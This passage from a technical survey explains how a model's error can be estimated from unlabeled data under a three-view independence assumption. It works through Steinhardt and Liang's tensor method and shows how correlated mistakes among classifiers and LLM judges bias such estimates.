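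The square root in the formula leaves a sign undetermined, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% produce the same agreement rates as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. *Fast and Three-rious* assumes that the signs are known.

Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, gave the problem its general form. Their method can work with a single classifier, but it requires the class frequencies, which might come from published disease statistics. If 75% of patients are healthy and a classifier with equal error rates in both classes calls 35% of them ill, its accuracy must be (0.75 − 0.35)/(2 × 0.75 − 1) = 80%. The calculation fails when the classes are equally common, because the classifier then predicts each class half the time regardless of its accuracy. In a simulation with a true accuracy of 75%, their estimates were 66%, 81% and 76.5% from 100, 250 and 500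 unlabeled examples. If the error rates differ between classes, a single classifier needs two unlabeled populations with different class frequencies, such as patients from two hospitals.

### From predictions to scores

Many models are trained and judged by a continuous loss. The most common is the log loss, −log p(y|x), which is small if the model gives the correct label y a high probability. This loss depends on the model's scores, so hard predictions alone don't determine it. Three vectors of scores can have a joint distribution of any shape, and the amount of data needed to estimate that shape directly grows exponentially with the number of classes k. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon, 2011) handled some continuous losses using known class frequencies, but according to Steinhardt and Liang, its method relies on the losses within each class being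 roughly Gaussian.

Steinhardt and Liang avoid both the known frequencies and the Gaussian shape through the three-view assumption, which has two parts. The input x must split into x_1, x_2 and x_3, which are independent given the label y on the new distribution. The loss must split in the same way:

L(x, y) = A(x) − f_1(x_1, y) − f_2(x_2, y) − f_3(x_3, y)

f_v(x_v, i) is the score that view v gives to class i, and A(x) doesn't depend on the label. A model with three neural networks, one for each view, satisfies the second part if it adds up their scores, converts the totals into probabilities with a softmax and uses the log loss. A(x) is then the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated totals. Logistic regression also qualifies if each of its features uses only one view. So does a sum of three hinge losses, one for each view, but not the ordinary hinge loss. Additional views can be merged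 into three, and independent scores are enough even if the raw inputs are dependent.

For each view, the conditional risk matrix C_v contains the average score given to class i when the true class is j:

(C_v)_ij = E[f_v(x_v, i) | y = j]

If these matrices and the class probabilities w_j were known, the risk would follow directly:

R = E[A(x)] − Σ_j w_j [(C_1)_jj + (C_2)_jj + (C_3)_jj]

The average of A needs no labels. The matrices come from the moments of the score vectors h_v, which list the scores that view v gives to all k classes. With c_vj for column j of C_v, independence gives

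E[h_v] = Σ_j w_j c_vj

E[h_v⊗h_u] = Σ_j w_j c_vj⊗c_uj, for two different views v and u

E[h_1⊗h_2⊗h_3] = Σ_j w_j c_1j⊗c_2j⊗c_3j

These are the equations of the general multi-view model, with labels in place of topics. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Average the scores and their products over the unlabeled examples.
2. Decompose the resulting tensor to estimate w and the three matrices, with the classes in an unknown order.
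3. Assign class names to the columns in the way that gives the lowest risk.
4. Put the results into the risk formula.

For ten classes, the unknowns are 300 average scores and nine free class probabilities. The method never estimates the distribution of the scores, so the number of unknowns stays the same however complicated that distribution is. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012) had already noted in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* that maximum likelihood can't be used with a model that specifies only the averages within each class, because such a model doesn't determine the probability of a particular observation.

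For example, suppose each of the three classifiers above adds 1 to the score of the class it predicts, and a softmax turns the total scores into probabilities. A is 3.05 when all three agree and 2.31 when they split. The agreement rates imply that all three agree 51% of the time, so A averages 2.69. The diagonal entries of the matrices are the accuracies, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to 2.4 for either class. The estimated log loss is therefore 2.69 − 2.4 = 0.29.

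This formula doesn't give the error rate of the softmax model's top choice, because that rate generally doesn't split into a sum over views. The log loss limits it, however, because when the top choice is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most one half and therefore a loss of at least 0.69. The error rate is thus at most the log loss divided by 0.69. This bound can be loose, as it is here, where it is 42% but the combined vote is wrong 9.8% of the time.

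### How much data the estimate needs

Theorem 1 in Steinhardt and Liang's paper says that, under the three-view assumption, the method can estimate the matrices and the class probabilities to within ε, up to the order of the classes. It succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of unlabeled examples it needs is

m = poly(k, 1/w_min, 1/s_min, τ) · log(2/δ)/ε²

where "poly" stands for some polynomial.

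The last factor is typical of estimating any average, and making failure much less likely takes little extra data. The probability of the rarest class, w_min, matters because the sample must contain enough examples of that class. The quantity τ is the average sum of the squared scores, and averages are harder to estimate when the scores vary widely.

The remaining quantity, s_min, is the smallest singular value of the three matrices and measures how well the weakest view distinguishes the classes. In the three-classifier example it is 0.4, the third classifier's a_v. If the views carry no information about the label, each score has the same average for every true class, so the columns of C_v coincide, s_min is zero, and no amount of data is enough. (The paper says that the rows coincide, but under its own definition of the matrix the columns do.) The same failure occurs even if just two classes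 have identical average scores in some view, for instance because the model cannot distinguish them.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the inputs, the number of parameters in the model, or how the model was trained. It holds even if the new data look nothing like the training data. Steinhardt and Liang compare this guarantee to a software contract. If the three-view assumption holds, the estimated error is close to the true error. The usual contract in machine learning is only that the test error is close to the training error if the training and test distributions are similar.

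The proof uses Theorem 7 of the 2012 paper by Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, not the 2014 theorem about the power method. The guarantee therefore applies to a procedure similar to Jennrich's, whereas Steinhardt and Liang used the power method in their experiments. The guarantee is also pessimistic about how much data is needed. *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and HMMs*, the conference version, requires the sampling error to shrink like 1/k⁵, where k is the number of classes, so doubling k could take about 1,000 times as much data even if nothing else changed. A preprint by Steinhardt and Liang describes the growth in practice as roughly cubic, which would mean eight times as much data.

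### Which class is which?

Unlabeled data can't reveal the names of the classes. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model that distinguishes images of 0 and 1. Swapping the meanings of the two labels after training would make every prediction wrong without changing the images or the model's scores.

The method therefore reports the optimistic risk, which is the lowest risk obtainable by renaming the classes. A standard matching algorithm finds the best renaming of k classes in about k³ steps, whereas checking every renaming of ten classes would mean comparing 3.6 million possibilities. The optimistic risk equals the true risk if, within each true class, the correct label has the lowest average loss. Otherwise it can be too low. In the three-classifier example, if the true accuracies were the alternative 10%, 20% and 30%, the true log loss would be 2.09, but the method would still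 report 0.29.

This limitation is serious for safety because a model that systematically mistakes one class for another can look accurate. Known class frequencies, which Donmez and colleagues assume, would identify which class is which if no two classes were equally common.

### From estimating the risk to reducing it

The same moments can also be used to train a model for the new distribution. Training requires the correct class names, which Steinhardt and Liang get from a seed model, defined as one whose optimistic risk equals its true risk. The seed model can come from a few labeled examples or from training on a related dataset, and it doesn't have to be very accurate.

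For logistic regression, the score is f_v(x_v, y) = θ·φ_v(x_v, y), where θ contains the model's parameters and φ_v the features of view v. The risk is then

R(θ) = E[A(θ; x)] − θ·φ̄, where φ̄ = Σ_v E[φ_v(x_v, y)]

The labels affect the risk only through φ̄, the average features of the correctly labeled data, and φ̄ doesn't depend on θ. One can therefore estimate φ̄ once and then minimize the formula over θ. This minimization is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

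The minimization also limits the length of θ to at most ρ. By Lemma 1, if the estimate of φ̄ is within ε of the truth, the resulting model's risk is at most 2ερ above the lowest risk achievable within that limit. An error of ε in φ̄ changes the estimated risk by at most ερ for any allowed θ. The bound is twice this because the error can make the chosen model look better than it is and the best model look worse.

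To estimate φ̄, the method adds the features to the score vectors and decomposes them together, so the features get their class names from the seed model. As with large vocabularies, random projections avoid building the full tensor. The estimation error must be smaller than the gap between the seed model's risk and the next-lowest risk it would have if the classes were renamed, or the names could be wrong.

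Learning typically takes about d times as much data as estimating the risk, where d is the number of parameters, and the same is true when the data is labeled. For other losses, the labels' contribution can change with θ, so the method must estimate the gradient of the risk again at each training step.

### Sequences and products of scores

Steinhardt and Liang extend the method to models that label every item in a sequence, such as each word in a sentence. If the data follow a hidden Markov model, the three views for each word's label are the earlier words, the word itself and the later words. If the model being evaluated has the same structure, its log loss splits into terms for neighboring pairs of labels and terms for single labels. The method estimates the average of each term and combines these averages, leaving out the labels at the two ends, where one view is missing.

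The loss can also be a product of one factor per view, as the exponential loss is. If f_v now stands for view v's factor, then within each class, independence makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages, so the risk is Σ_j w_j (C_1)_jj (C_2)_jj (C_3)_jj. The method also works for sums of such products, such as the error of a majority vote, which has one term for each combination of right and wrong predictions that makes the vote wrong. For the three classifiers, these terms add up to the 9.8%.

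## How well does the estimate hold up when its assumptions fail?

Steinhardt and Liang tested their method only on images constructed to satisfy the three-view assumption. The evidence on cases where views share mistakes comes from calculations and from later work, most of which studies combining noisy labels or panels of language models.

### The digit experiments

Steinhardt and Liang made each test image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked a digit from 0 to 9, drew three images of it at random and interleaved them, taking every third pixel from each. The pixels from each source image form one view. The source images share only the digit, so the views are independent given the label.

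To create a distribution shift, they dimmed each pixel by a factor of exp(a(r − 0.4)), where r is the pixel's distance from the center, scaled to at most 1, and a sets the strength. The training images had a = 0, and the test images had values from 0 to 10. At a = 5, a pixel at distance 1 is about 20 times dimmer. This changes the images a lot, but it can't make the views dependent because it multiplies each pixel by a fixed number.

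They trained a model on 10,000 images and estimated its risk from 10,000 test images without using the labels. They compared this estimate with two simpler ones. Validation error is the model's error on held-out images from the training distribution, so it doesn't change as the test images get dimmer. Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, and it equals the risk only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The tensor power method estimated the risk accurately across the range of dimming. Numerically adjusting the parameters so that their moments fit the measured ones more closely gave slightly better estimates.

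A second experiment trained a new model on the unlabeled test images, starting from a seed model trained on undimmed images. With strong dimming, the new model was far better than the seed model and nearly matched an oracle trained on dimmed images. With little dimming, it was worse than the seed model, probably because of sampling error. The estimated risk wouldn't normally reveal this, because training minimizes it and so makes the new model look at least as good as the seed model on the same data.

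Seed models trained on only 300 labeled images generally worked too, but the results varied more. The decomposition sometimes started from a bad point, so Steinhardt and Liang trained a different seed model with a smaller step size. A user with no test labels would need some way to notice the bad starting point.

### The reviewers' objections

NIPS accepted Steinhardt and Liang's paper and published six reviews of it. One reviewer described the assumptions as somewhat mild, but four called the three-view assumption strong or asked how realistic it was. One of the four noted that if the features within each class are Gaussian, every covariance between views must be zero. Another compared the assumption to naive Bayes, which treats all features as independent given the class, and wrote that this "almost never holds". That reviewer also asked whether the assumption could be tested and how robust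 the results were without it, and wanted experiments on more than one dataset.

The comparison with naive Bayes is a little unfair, because features within a view may depend on each other in any way. Independence between views is still hard to achieve. If each view took every third pixel of an ordinary MNIST image, pixels from the same pen stroke would end up in different views, and a slanted 7 would be slanted in all three.

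The paper's partial remedy is to add what it calls a mediating variable. Suppose people write the digit 4 with either an open or closed top. The views are then dependent given the digit, but they may be independent given both the digit and the style. The method can treat each style as a separate hidden class and then combine the results for each digit.

If each of the ten digits has two styles, there are 20 hidden classes, but the model produces only ten scores per view. The decomposition requires the conditional risk matrix to have linearly independent columns, which is impossible with ten rows and 20 columns because the rank is at most 10. The remedy is to add ten scores per view whose averages differ between styles, recover the larger matrix, and take the original scores from its first ten rows. This requires finding those extra scores and knowing how many styles exist. As a reviewer pointed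 out, the paper has no experiments on its extensions.

Steinhardt and Liang also left two questions open. One was whether the risk can still be estimated when the three views are partly dependent, and how the amount of dependence affects the number of views needed. The other was whether two independent views are enough for an upper bound on the risk. They were optimistic that weaker assumptions could suffice because many somewhat dependent views would produce Gaussian losses, for which Balasubramanian and colleagues had already obtained results.

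### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

The three classifiers from the earlier example, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, show how large the error can be. If their mistakes are independent, the first two are both wrong on 2% of examples and agree on 74%. Now suppose they share some mistakes and are both wrong on 5%. Their accuracies are the same as before, but they agree on 80% of examples, so E12 rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The formula gives

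a1² = E12·E13/E23 = 0.60 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.80

and the first classifier's estimated accuracy is 94.7%. Its estimated error rate is therefore about half the true one.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate if 1 and 2 share mistakes | Estimate if 2 and 3 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 94.7% | 82.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 70% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

In general, multiplying E12 by a factor c multiplies a1 and a2 by √c and divides a3 by √c. Classifiers that share mistakes look better than they are, and the remaining one looks worse. The estimated ranking can also change. In the last column, the second and third classifiers are wrong together on 9% of examples instead of 6%, and the best classifier is ranked second.

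The effect on a majority vote is worse. When the first two classifiers share mistakes, the vote's true error rate rises from 9.8% to 11.0%, but the rate calculated from the estimated accuracies falls to 7.3%. More unlabeled data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

An estimated accuracy above 100% would be a sign that something is wrong, but here that happens only if the first two classifiers agree on more than 87.5% of examples. At that level of agreement, they share nearly all of the first classifier's mistakes. Three identical classifiers always agree, so the formula gives each one an accuracy of 100%, whatever its true accuracy.

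### Can unlabeled data reveal the dependence?

With three classifiers and two classes, a good fit is not evidence of independence. The general model has seven unknowns and the predictions give seven observable numbers, so the model can often fit dependent data perfectly.

With three classes, three classifiers can produce 27 combinations of predictions. The frequencies of these combinations sum to one, so only 26 can vary freely. The unknowns are two class frequencies and six error rates for each classifier, or 20 in total. Independence therefore imposes six conditions that the data can violate. Checking these conditions is only a partial test of independence, because some kinds of dependence also satisfy them.

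A fourth classifier also makes a test possible. In the simple model with equally common classes, independence implies that

E12·E34 = E13·E24 = E14·E23

because each product equals a1a2a3a4. Suppose the fourth classifier has an accuracy of 75% and shares no mistakes with the others. If the first two share mistakes as above, the first product is 0.12 and the other two are 0.096. The mismatch shows that either classifiers 1 and 2 or classifiers 3 and 4 are dependent.

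But if all four share mistakes to a similar degree, every pair's average product can rise by the same factor. The three products then stay equal, so the test does not detect the shared mistakes, and every accuracy estimate is too high.

### Weak supervision with dependent sources

Fetaya and colleagues extended label-free estimation to dependent classifiers in 2016, the same year as Steinhardt and Liang's paper. Much of the later work was on weak supervision. For example, to label television interviews with Bernie Sanders, an analyst might combine a face-recognition program with a search of the captions. Two caption searches would probably make some of the same mistakes.

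*Fast and Three-rious* introduced FlyingSquid in 2020, a program that can handle sources known to depend on each other. The user supplies a graph of these dependencies, and the program applies the three-classifier formula only to triplets that are independent given the label. On tasks with simple dependencies, it estimated the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier systems, and the resulting labels and models were as good or better. The graph can also be estimated from the sources' votes, but any dependence missing from it still distorts the estimated accuracies.

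Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, analyzed the error caused by ignoring dependencies between sources. For m sources with d unmodeled dependent pairs, their bound on the error contains a term proportional to d/m, which remains however much unlabeled data there is. Labeled data avoids this term because each source's accuracy can be measured separately. Even with labels, dependence can still cause errors when the sources are combined.

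The correction estimates a source's accuracy from every triplet that includes it and takes the median. With ten sources, each source belongs to 36 triplets. If a source depends on one other source, eight of its triplets contain both. The other 28 give the correct accuracy when there is enough data, so the median is also correct. With enough sources, the method works as long as the number of dependent pairs grows more slowly than the square of the number of sources. It can't help in the basic three-view setting, which has only one triplet.

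Chen and colleagues also tested the correction on real weak-supervision data, using equal amounts of labeled and unlabeled data. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100, was 64.81 without labels, 68.12 with the median correction and 71.79 with labels. The correction closed a little under half of the gap.

### How often language models share mistakes

According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), most recent methods for estimating accuracy under distribution shift rely mainly on heuristics based on the model's own outputs, such as its confidence. They don't use independent views. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says these methods commonly assume covariate shift. Agreement matters more in evaluating language models, where several models can answer the same question or grade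 the same output. Each model then acts as a view, and estimating error from their agreement works only if the models' mistakes are independent.

Different models' errors usually aren't independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
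|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models shared more mistakes if they came from the same company. They also shared more if both were more accurate, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A dependency graph based on company names would not have linked these two models.

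Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested independence directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

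9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with about 94% for independent judges.

Some items are harder than others, which makes models fail together even if they have nothing else in common. But grouping the items into three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, and grouping them into ten explained 13.5%. The cause matters little for error estimation, because shared difficulty also violates independence given the label. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that independence, was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than the plain vote. Using only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

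In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested two existing label-free estimators of model accuracy on nine small language models that answered 1,440 multiple-choice questions. One estimator uses only how often pairs of models agree, and the other treats the verdicts of a voting rule as provisional labels. Both ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but they overestimated every model's accuracy, on average by 14 percentage points for the first and 10 for the second.

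Rozza and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than independence predicts. The pattern in the estimates also matches the case where all classifiers share mistakes to a similar degree, in which every estimate is too high but the order is right. Rozza and colleagues don't say that shared mistakes caused the pattern.

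Ranking the models correctly can be enough for some purposes. Rozza and colleagues' own method estimates one reliability per model from unlabeled answers and uses it to weight that model's answers. On 1,560 questions, the combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the weights came from labeled questions. Adding a shared source of error to the statistical model made the combined answers slightly less accurate.

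Agreement can also be a good guide to accuracy when most models are usually right. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compared four models, in eight configurations, on symbols like those on an eye chart. Each configuration's rate of agreement with the majority answer was nearly equal to its true accuracy. One had 97.2% agreement and 97.0% accuracy, and another had 44.2% and 43.0%. The exception was a chart on which every symbol pointed right. The models tended to answer "right" regardless of the symbol, so their agreement on that chart is weak evidence of how well they read it.

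### Modeling the shared cause

The model can also include the cause of the shared mistakes. Some researchers assume the dependence is hierarchical, as when crowd workers belong to different organizations. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that this assumption suits language models poorly, because their training data, architectures and prompts overlap in too many ways.

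*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the judges' scores depend on two hidden variables, the quality of an answer and a confounder such as its length. This resembles the mediating variable from 2016. Each combination of quality and confounder is a separate hidden class, so there are four classes if both variables have two values.

The tensor method first uses the correlations between scores to separate direct links between judges from the influence of hidden variables. It then sorts the judges into three groups, with no direct links between groups, and uses the groups as the views. Decomposing the third moment gives the average scores and the frequency of each of the four classes.

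The method still has to determine which classes represent good answers. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share. If the judges respond more consistently to length than to quality, the method can pick the wrong classes, though a small labeled sample could reveal the mistake.

On six datasets of human preferences and toxicity labels, with panels of 11 to 20 models, the tensor method was always more accurate than majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. It averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for majority voting and 62% for Dawid and Skene's method. These figures measure the accuracy of the panel's combined verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence that the method would estimate a single model's risk correctly.

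Kohli argues that methods like this face the same limit as voting, because models from different families share almost as many mistakes as models from the same family. This casts doubt on whether choosing judges from different companies will help, but modeling a confounder, meaning a cause that all the judges share, might still help. The aggregation methods Kohli compared were Dawid and Skene's method and two kinds of weighted voting, none of which models a confounder.
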